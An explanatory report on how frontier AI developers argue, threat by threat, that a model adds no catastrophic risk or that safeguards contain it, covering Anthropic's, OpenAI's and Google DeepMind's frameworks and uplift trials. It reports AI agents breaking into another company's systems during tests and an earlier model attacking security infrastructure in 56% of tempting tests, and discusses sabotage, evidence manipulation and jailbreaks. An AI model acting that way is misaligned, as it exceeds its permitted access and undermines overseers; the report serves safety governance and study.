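# Safety arguments made one threat model at a time: showing that an AI system does not add to a risk, or that safeguards contain it

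## What is a safety argument made one threat model at a time?

A safety argument made one threat model at a time is a written justification for building or releasing an AI system, with a separate argument for each way the system might help cause a catastrophe. One part might deal with a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, another with an AI system that sabotages the company running it. The developer has to show that each risk is low. It can argue that the system adds nothing noticeable to the risk, usually because the system is not capable enough, or it can accept that the system is capable enough and argue that safeguards keep the risk low. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, have moved towards arguments of this kind. The fullest public examples come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude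 models.

### The basic terms

A *threat model* is a specific account of who or what could cause a catastrophe, by which route, and what part an AI system would play. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, a threat model combines an actor, a path of attack, a type of harm and a "bottleneck", which is an ability the actor lacks and the AI model might supply. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to spread a dangerous pathogen asks a chatbot to explain certain laboratory steps they cannot get past alone.

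*Uplift* is how much more an actor can achieve with the AI system than without it. If novices with a model complete a difficult laboratory task more often than novices with only a search engine, the difference in success rates is the model's uplift.

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to matter. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

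*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm from a capable model. A typical one is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks messages about weapons. Other safeguards limit who may use the model, monitor how people use it, and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

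*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If the safeguard is a classifier, the residual risk includes the chance that a patient attacker finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that the classifier misses, and gets what he needs before anyone notices. Developers can measure residual risk in absolute terms, as its total size, or in marginal terms, as what their model adds to the risk from similar models that others already offer. If a rival's model without safeguards already gives the same help, a second model without safeguards may have a small marginal risk even though its absolute risk is large.

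A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company might write one for its board before it opens a new model to the public, to explain why no user could get serious help with a weapon from it.

A developer can make a *non-contribution argument*, which is the claim that a system would not noticeably raise a given risk even without special safeguards. The alternative is a *mitigation argument*, which is the claim that the system could raise the risk but the safeguards in place keep it low.

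### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a single failure can kill many people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their origin to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Engineers in those sectors had followed design rules, and inspectors checked that they complied. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under the safety case approach, the developer had to explain why the system was safe, and a reviewer could treat it as unsafe until convinced by the explanation.

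The method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. Under that standard, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and it must show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Some safety engineers think they create false confidence, though most practitioners consider them effective.

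A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an imaginary chatbot:

- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The arguments connect the objectives to the facts. Here the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and divides that claim into a set of "red lines", dangerous abilities that the system must not have.
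- The evidence supports each claim. It includes test results, a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary chatbot is open to anyone with a free account, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff, and the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software. Once the model outgrows that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

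Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it has a gap. The evidence bears on whether the model crosses the red lines, but no test on the list could measure a probability as small as one in ten million. The claim that a model below every red line is safe enough therefore depends on experts having put the lines in the right places. Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer must defend its choice of thresholds as well as show that it kept to them. That requirement separates a safety case, which has to reach a conclusion about outcomes, from a compliance report, which only has to show that the developer ran the tests its policy requires.

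### Why one model needs several arguments

A nuclear reactor can fail in many ways, but the worst failures lead to much the same harm, a release of radioactive material, and the same operator, cooling systems and containment building are there to prevent it. A single safety case with one main objective can therefore cover these failures. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable single danger. Millions of people use it for many different purposes, its developer uses it to write software and run research, and the catastrophes people fear from these uses have little in common.

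The table of threats in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows this contrast. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the actor is an individual or a small team outside the company, using the public product or stolen weights. The listed measures are restrictions on what the model will answer, quick detection of misuse, resistance to jailbreaks and precautions against theft. For sabotage, the actor is the AI system itself, which might use its access inside the company to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. For this threat, Anthropic lists compartmentalisation, code review, internal monitoring and tests of whether the model tends to deceive.

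A safeguard can be decisive in one argument and irrelevant in another, so a single verdict on all the safeguards would be uninformative. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from inserting a flaw into the company's code. Protecting the weights from theft does not stop this either, because the model is already inside the company's systems. When models become able to automate research, Anthropic also considers the threat from employees with privileged access, including the chief executive, who may use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

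The same model can also need a mitigation argument for one threat and a non-contribution argument for another. By February 2026, Anthropic had been running its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse for nine months, because it could no longer rule out that its models would help with such misuse. That same month, it made a claim about what a model could not do, judging that Claude Opus 4.6 was still short of the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company (Anthropic, 2026).

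Separate arguments can also be reviewed separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its periodic public assessment of catastrophic risk, has a chapter on the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The chapter's argument consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic's list of ways they could do harm is sufficient. A reader who rejects one claim can see which other parts of the argument depend on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different threat, the automation of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could therefore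 accept the conclusion about one threat and dispute a step in the argument for it without having to review the rest of the report.

### From lists of controls to arguments

Developers started with if-then rules rather than arguments. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company would bring in a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability (Anthropic, 2026). Each set was a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in as the technology became clearer. It also fixed parts of its testing method in advance, including how often to test and how wide a margin to keep below the next level. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

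Version 2, in October 2024, replaced the prespecified tests with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or raise needless alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company named safety cases as an inspiration.

The later text of version 2.2 required Anthropic, in making such a case, to map the most likely and most serious threat models and test for the abilities they depend on. It had to test models without their safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the ability being tested, and to use the tools and prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also had to estimate how much results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make the case, it had to act as though the model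 had crossed the threshold, which counted against releasing it under the existing safeguards.

Uncertainty soon became normal. Anthropic reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also found that it had to make judgements "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automating research.

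Version 3, in February 2026, made the argument central. For each threat in its table, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make "a strong argument" that the catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, or that AI systems will not cause it. The table mentions measures that such an argument will probably need, but does not prescribe a complete set. Anthropic explains that lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it preferred to specify what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, changes some thresholds but keeps this approach.

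Anthropic recommends the strong argument to the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it regardless of what competitors do. It reasons that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the world may be less safe. Its own commitments are weaker, and include maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing Risk Reports that assess the residual risk of each threat. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic has dropped two commitments: to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to make the affirmative case on misaligned models that version 2 required at the threshold for automated research. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, in particular because they think the Risk Reports and a new public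 list of safety goals make the company more transparent and help to compensate for what it dropped. On balance, they also prefer candour about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

Even if a company fully honours the move from lists of controls to arguments, outsiders will find its safety harder to assess. They can check a list item by item, but they have to judge an argument, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that a flexible standard the company can rewrite at any time depends on trusting the company. He is right as long as the developer is the only judge of its own case. The advantage of requiring an argument is that a developer cannot meet the standard by completing a list of controls that no longer matches the danger.

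### The two possible answers

Suppose a company is about to release a small chatbot, and the threat model is a science graduate who wants to spread a pathogen. Specialists list the steps where such a person usually gets stuck. Testers take a version of the model that refuses nothing, give it good tools, and ask it for help with those steps. Its answers are vague or wrong, and people who rely on it get no further than people with a search engine. The company can therefore make a non-contribution argument. It needs no special filter for this threat, and stealing the weights would not help a thief make a weapon.

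Two years later the company has a much stronger model, and the same testers get correct and detailed answers, so the old argument no longer holds. The company puts classifiers around the model, watches for accounts that keep probing them, tightens the security of the weights and pays skilled outsiders to try to break through the safeguards. When the graduate asks his question, the model refuses. He rephrases it, the classifier blocks the reply, and the company closes his account. The company now argues that the safeguards keep him from getting the knowledge, even though it is still in the model. This is a mitigation argument, and its evidence comes from attacks on the safeguards instead of tests of the model's ability. It also needs more upkeep than the earlier argument, because one reliable jailbreak could suddenly invalidate it.

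Under version 2.2, either argument was enough for release, but if Anthropic relied on mitigations, it also had to confirm that the model was still far from the next set of thresholds. The ASL-3 security standard, for example, did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected further tests to show that the model would add little to what such programmes could already do. A company whose safeguards stop a graduate from misusing its model may still need to argue that the model does not add to the risk from a government laboratory.

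## How is the argument put together?

The argument is structured as a tree. The top is an overall claim about the system, for example that releasing a certain model to the public keeps the risk of catastrophe low. The next level is the list of threat models, which the developer has to defend as complete enough. At the level below, the developer has to choose either a non-contribution argument or a mitigation argument for each threat model, and together these arguments have to support the overall claim.

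### Every threat needs an answer

For each threat on the list, the developer must show either that the system does not add to the risk or that safeguards contain it. The overall claim holds only if the developer succeeds for every threat, so strong evidence that the system does not sabotage its developer cannot make up for a weak filter against questions about pathogens.

The developer also has to assess the total risk, because several small risks can add up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) requires the company to analyse the residual risk from each threat, assess the overall risk, and then explain whether the benefits justify it. That last step means Anthropic's top-level claim can be weaker than "the risk is low", because a company could accept a considerable risk if it thought the benefits were large enough.

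A non-contribution argument can fail because the developer overlooked an ability that the attacker lacks and the model supplies, and a mitigation argument can fail because the developer overlooked a way for the attacker to get the model's help, such as stealing its weights.

It makes sense to try the non-contribution argument first, because if it succeeds, jailbreaks and stolen weights don't matter for that threat. The argument has to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so the developer must give it up if tests reveal the ability or leave serious doubt about it. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. It had not yet established that Astra was that capable.

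If neither argument works, the overall claim fails for the developer's intended use, and the remedy depends on the threat. To address misuse by outsiders, the developer can strengthen its filters, limit the model to vetted customers, or keep it in-house, and then argue the case again for the narrower use. Keeping the model in-house does not prevent sabotage, because the AI system would do its damage inside the company. The developer would have to cut the system's access, or stop using or training it. If no version of the proposed use passes, the developer should wait until one does.

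The companies' written rules follow this logic only in part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing a model at the highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in others.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

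Anthropic's table of threats, the core of version 3, has four rows. Each row starts with a threshold, the point at which it is no longer enough to say that the model is too weak to pose the threat, and ends with the argument that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer should then be able to make.

| Threshold | Who might cause the catastrophe | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | They do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights |
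| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed teams | The same, to a higher standard |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | It will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research in key fields | Groups backed by leading states, the developer's own staff, and AI systems | No user, thief or insider gets significant help towards a catastrophe, and the AI systems are unlikely to cause one themselves |

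The two rows on weapons are the simplest example of how the opponents grow stronger. For non-novel weapons, the safeguards only have to withstand small teams and opportunistic thieves. For novel weapons, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to break the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic suggests security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. Evidence that safeguards meet the standard for non-novel weapons does not show that they meet the standard for novel ones, because a filter that stops a lone graduate may fail against a team that can search for months for a way past it.

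In the row on misaligned systems, Anthropic allows the developer a fairly simple argument, based on what its AI systems cannot do, while sabotage is merely plausible. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add safeguards and evidence of how the systems tend to behave. The row therefore covers the move from a non-contribution argument to a mitigation argument. Its threshold depends on use as well as ability, because it applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets. A model that never leaves an isolated test computer might stay below the threshold, but the same model would cross it once the company let it write and run the code that trains its successors.

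Automated research calls for three arguments at once: one about users and thieves, one about insiders, and one about the AI systems. The evidence is also harder to trust, because by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore asks for "very high evidentiary standards", including a thorough analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A developer assessing the graduate with a pathogen can usually trust its own test records, but here it has to justify that trust before using them.

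Anthropic is more cautious in forecasting its own performance where the opponents are strongest. It expects to meet its recommendations for non-novel weapons and for misaligned systems, but doesn't guarantee either. For novel weapons, it makes no such forecast, but plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats early. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which it could do without meeting the recommended standard.

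*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and was still working out the implications. Crossing a threshold obliges the developer to make a more demanding argument but does not show that the risk is high, so METR could suspect that the threshold had been crossed earlier and still accept that the risk was low.

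### What changed between February and July

Anthropic has revised three of the four thresholds since version 3 came out, leaving only the row on non-novel weapons unchanged. The changes matter because a threshold's wording determines when the developer must make the harder argument.

The largest rewrite concerns novel weapons. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at giving actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has depended on whether a model can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it enables this team to design and deploy a weapon that,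 with only the best AI models of 2023, would require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

The new threshold includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one required far greater damage. But a model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work without replacing the missing specialist would not cross the new threshold, though it could have crossed the old one. The new threshold is also easier to apply, because evaluators can ask leading specialists to judge whether the model does their part of the work.

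Anthropic renamed the sabotage row, previously called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", but did not change its substance. It revised the threshold for automated research twice. The February threshold was a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities.

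Models cross the current threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. In July Anthropic explained that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It wants the threshold to mark when AI systems start improving AI systems at a growing rate, and concedes that this has been hard to define.

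### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the two arguments relate. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose that 100 people or groups a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack, and that without AI each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.1 expected successes a year, or one every ten years. Suppose also that the developer allows its model to add at most 0.05 expected successes a year, or one every twenty years.

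A weak model raises the chance of success to 0.11% for anyone who uses it. A strong model raises it to 0.5%. The expected number of extra successes a year is

extra successes = attempts × share of attempts that get the model's help × rise in the chance of success.

Without safeguards, every attempt gets help, so the weak model adds 100 × 1 × 0.01% = 0.01 successes a year and the strong one adds 100 × 1 × 0.4% = 0.4. If safeguards stop nine in ten attempts from getting help, the strong model adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.4% = 0.04.

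| Case | Attempts with help | Expected successes a year | Extra successes a year | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Weak model, no safeguards | 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Strong model, no safeguards | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Strong model, 10% of attempts get help | 10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Strong model, 13% of attempts get help | 13 | 0.152 | 0.052 | No |

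A non-contribution argument is enough for the weak model, because that model stays within the limit even if every safeguard fails. The strong model needs a mitigation argument, which has little room for error. The limit allows the model to help with at most 12.5% of attempts, so one new jailbreak that raises the share from 10% to 13% would defeat the argument.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that a real developer would have to defend. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a model that makes an attack look feasible might encourage more people to try. If the strong model led to 30 more attempts a year, and safeguards still stopped nine in ten attackers from getting its help, the expected number of successes would rise to 0.182. This is 0.082 more than without the model, well over the limit.

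The example also treats the people who get past the safeguards as typical, but someone who can defeat a classifier may be better than average at the rest of the attack. Suppose those ten would succeed 0.2% of the time alone and 1% of the time with help. The strong model would then add 0.08 successes a year, even though the safeguards blocked as many attempts as before.

Nobody can measure such small chances directly. The limit of 0.05 corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.15% when everyone has access. To detect that rise at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need roughly 78,000 attempts in each of two groups, one with the model and one without. Developers therefore test the steps that lead to an attack, and have to argue separately for the link between those steps and the final outcome.

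Real frameworks also lack the numerical threshold that makes the example's answer definite. In its table, Anthropic asks whether a catastrophe becomes "significantly" more likely, and OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither defines its term with a number. Two experts could agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether 0.04 extra successes a year is acceptable. The verdict can also depend on whether the world "without the model" still contains similar models from other companies.

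### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the work

OpenAI addresses the two questions in separate documents. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report covers what stops people from doing harm with it or the model from doing harm itself. OpenAI acknowledges that this parallels an arrangement Anthropic introduced in October 2024. Anthropic has since moved to a single Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and its riskier internal ones together. OpenAI's process is tied more closely to individual deployments, because a new deployment needs review if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses.

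OpenAI tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the *Critical* threshold could create a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. These levels resemble Anthropic's two rows on weapons, although the companies measure help against different baseline years.

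The higher threshold also requires safeguards earlier. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before deploying it, but for a Critical model it must have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is because a very capable model could escape its test environment or be stolen before any customer used it.

The Capabilities Report starts with automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the results as a lower bound on what users might eventually get from it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials. If the group finds that the model is below the High threshold, the non-contribution argument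 succeeds, and the model needs no special safeguards for that risk.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the Safeguards Report has to match each route to harm with safeguards, give evidence of how well they work, and assess the residual risk. OpenAI also sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. In the worked example, the minimum might be that no more than 12.5% of attempts get help. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

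The two documents overlap somewhat. OpenAI's list of claims that could support a Safeguards Report on a misaligned model includes the claim that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own. One would expect to find a claim about what a model cannot do in a Capabilities Report. It belongs in the Safeguards Report because a model can be good enough at hacking to help a criminal but too unreliable to run an attack alone. A developer may therefore need a mitigation argument about criminals and a non-contribution argument about the model acting by itself, even though both concern the same skill.

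Astra was the first model to reach the highest level in OpenAI's process. After the doubts of early August, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests by experts, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

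The mitigation argument covered misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added classifiers and limits on access to prevent misuse. On unauthorised action, OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security infrastructure in tests that tempted it to do so, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. A separate monitoring system can stop Astra if it acts outside its task.

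These results support the argument, but they cannot replace the invented 10% in the worked example. The refusal rate was measured on a fixed set of test requests and covers only one of several layers of protection. Real attackers choose their own requests and try again when they fail. The announcement also contains no estimate of the residual risk, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much room for error OpenAI has.

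The episode also tested the instruction to halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into another company's systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The slowdown was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before it had established what Astra could do. But a reader of the framework would have expected a period in which Astra was officially Critical and its development had stopped, and OpenAI never announced one.

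OpenAI has promised to revise the framework so that it covers training and deployment together. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, already groups the safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model; and protections against misuse and misalignment once the public can use it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work in a similar way. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company's early-warning tests have an alert threshold, which is meant to be crossed before a model reaches such a level. Once a model reaches a level for misuse, the company develops safeguards and a safety case for them, and an internal governance body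 must find that case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind uses "safety case" mainly for what this report calls a mitigation argument, although a finding that a model is below the level also has to support an argument about safety.

In all these schemes, a wrong finding about capability can do more damage than a wrong finding about one safeguard. A developer that wrongly concludes its model cannot help an attacker may have built no safeguards against that attacker, whereas monitoring or access controls may still catch an attacker who gets past a weak classifier.

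## How can a developer show that a model does not add to the risk of misuse?

The chance of a successful attack is too small to measure, so a non-contribution argument about misuse has to rely on indirect tests. The argument has six steps, and each depends on an assumption that a reviewer can dispute.

### The six steps

The developer begins by naming the attacker and the baseline, which is what that attacker could achieve without the model. For known weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background. In the system card for Claude 4, the report published with those models in May 2025, Anthropic measured these people's success against what was possible with the tools available in 2023. This assumes that they are the attackers who matter, but a model that is useless to a novice might save a trained microbiologist months of work. The developer also has to justify the baseline,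 which can stay fixed at a past date or move as other companies release models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that a moving baseline can gradually raise the accepted level of risk.

Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the developer next chooses stand-in tasks that need similar skills, such as drafting a plan, answering questions about viruses or handling harmless organisms. It then assumes that how much a model helps with these tasks indicates how much it would help with an attack, but the two can be far from proportional. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each. He succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a model raises his chance to 80% at every step, he succeeds about once in nine. A test of single steps would find a 1.6-fold improvement, although his overall chance had risen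 about 110-fold. But if one of the ten steps is laboratory handwork that the model cannot teach, and his chance there stays at 1%, he succeeds only about once in 750 attempts, even with the model's help on the other nine.

The developer also has to draw out the model's full ability, normally by giving good tools and prompts to a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. This assumes that the testers get at least as much from the model as an attacker would. In one test of virology planning, Anthropic found that the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, so a version without safeguards does not always perform best.

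Before seeing the results, the developer sets a rule-out level and a rule-in level. If the score is below the rule-out level, the developer will treat the model as too weak to matter. A score above the rule-in level is high enough to show that the model has the dangerous ability, and a score between the two levels is inconclusive. Setting the levels beforehand stops the developer from moving them to suit the result, but it requires a way to convert a score into a risk. Anthropic relies on a probabilistic model for that conversion and admits that it is unsure how measured uplift carries over to the real world.

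The comparison works best with two groups of people, one with the model and one without. The groups should be alike in every other way, and large enough that a few unusually able people cannot decide the outcome. Finally, the developer needs a margin between the result and the rule-out level that is larger than the combined effect of chance, ability that the testers missed, and better tools after release.

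### Anthropic's planning trial

Comparisons of this kind are expensive, and few companies have published any. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic ran a trial for its Claude 4 models in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude that had extended reasoning and research tools but no safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic judged that the risk would remain acceptable if the groups with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a score five times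 as high would mean significant additional risk.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, the cheaper and weaker model, scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times the control group's score. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. All participants made critical errors that would have made their plans fail.

With the control group at 25%, the rule-out level of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 average. No score could have reached the rule-in level of five, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control average. Anthropic also had a second trigger for ruling the dangerous ability in, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means a score of 80%.

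If the control average is exact, the range for Opus 4 runs from 50% to 76%, or about 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, so it includes values both below and above the limit. Sonnet 4's range, about 1.2 to 2.1 times the control score, stays below it. Anthropic's system card does not define "±", and how much confidence these ranges deserve depends on its meaning. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed, the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average, or a 95% confidence interval. The table shows what each reading implies, assuming nine people in each group and an exact control average.

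| If "±" is | 95% range for Opus 4 | 95% range for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 2.1 to 2.9 times | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| A 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.0 times | 1.2 to 2.1 times |
| A standard error | 1.3 to 3.7 times | 0.7 to 2.7 times |

On every reading, Opus 4's range includes the limit of 2.8 and Sonnet 4's stays below it, so the missing definition does not change the conclusion. Uncertainty about the control group's average could change it. If the true average were 15%, which is well within the stated ± 13 points, Sonnet 4's 42% would be exactly 2.8 times as high. If it were 38%, even Opus 4's score would be only about 1.7 times as high.

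A trial of this size could not have settled whether the ratio for Opus 4 lies below 2.8. If "±" is a standard deviation and the true averages are 25% and 63%, Anthropic would have needed about 240 people in each group to show this with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The number is this large mainly because the limit is 2.8 times the control group's average, so any error in that average is also multiplied by 2.8.

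### Why Anthropic protected Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4

Since a result near the limit counts against the developer, Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections even though it had not established that the model was dangerous. The choice is sensible because leaving out necessary filters could help someone cause a pandemic, which is far worse than annoying some biologists with unnecessary ones.

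The trial's result for Sonnet 4 was better, but too uncertain to justify weaker protections by itself, so Anthropic combined it with other tests. Deloitte staff experienced in biosecurity questioned both models over three days. They reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the route to a weapon, and only slight improvement from Sonnet 4. In two long tests where the models worked on virology tasks by themselves, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64. Anthropic's rule-out level was 0.5 and its rule-in level was 0.8, so both of Sonnet 4's scores were inconclusive.

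The case for Sonnet 4 rested on several fairly weak tests that supported the same conclusion. Another gap was that the planning trial used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The conclusion was reasonable, particularly since Sonnet 4 did little better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 1.53 times the control average. The case would have been stronger if Anthropic had tested the final model and published the uncertainty of the ratio.

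In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still relied on the same trial to separate the models that need ASL-3 protections from those that do not. Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models had only basic protections, including refusal training, usage rules and ways to report dangerous answers. Anthropic judged that these models posed a low catastrophic risk because their abilities were limited, so its argument did not depend on the basic protections working. But the margin was narrowing, as Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, scored 0.76 on one of the virology tasks, close to the 0.8 that Anthropic listed as the ASL-3 threshold.

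### Why the argument weakens as models improve

A test is useful for ruling out danger only while some models fail it. Human experts average 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic treated that score as its level of concern. Sonnet 3.7 exceeded that level before the Claude 4 models came out. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. It also beat the human baseline in all four parts of a set of laboratory biology questions, including one that Opus 4 had failed. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced in September, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.8 level for both, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also plans to retire a test of DNA design because the automatic grading can reject workable answers and accept useless ones.

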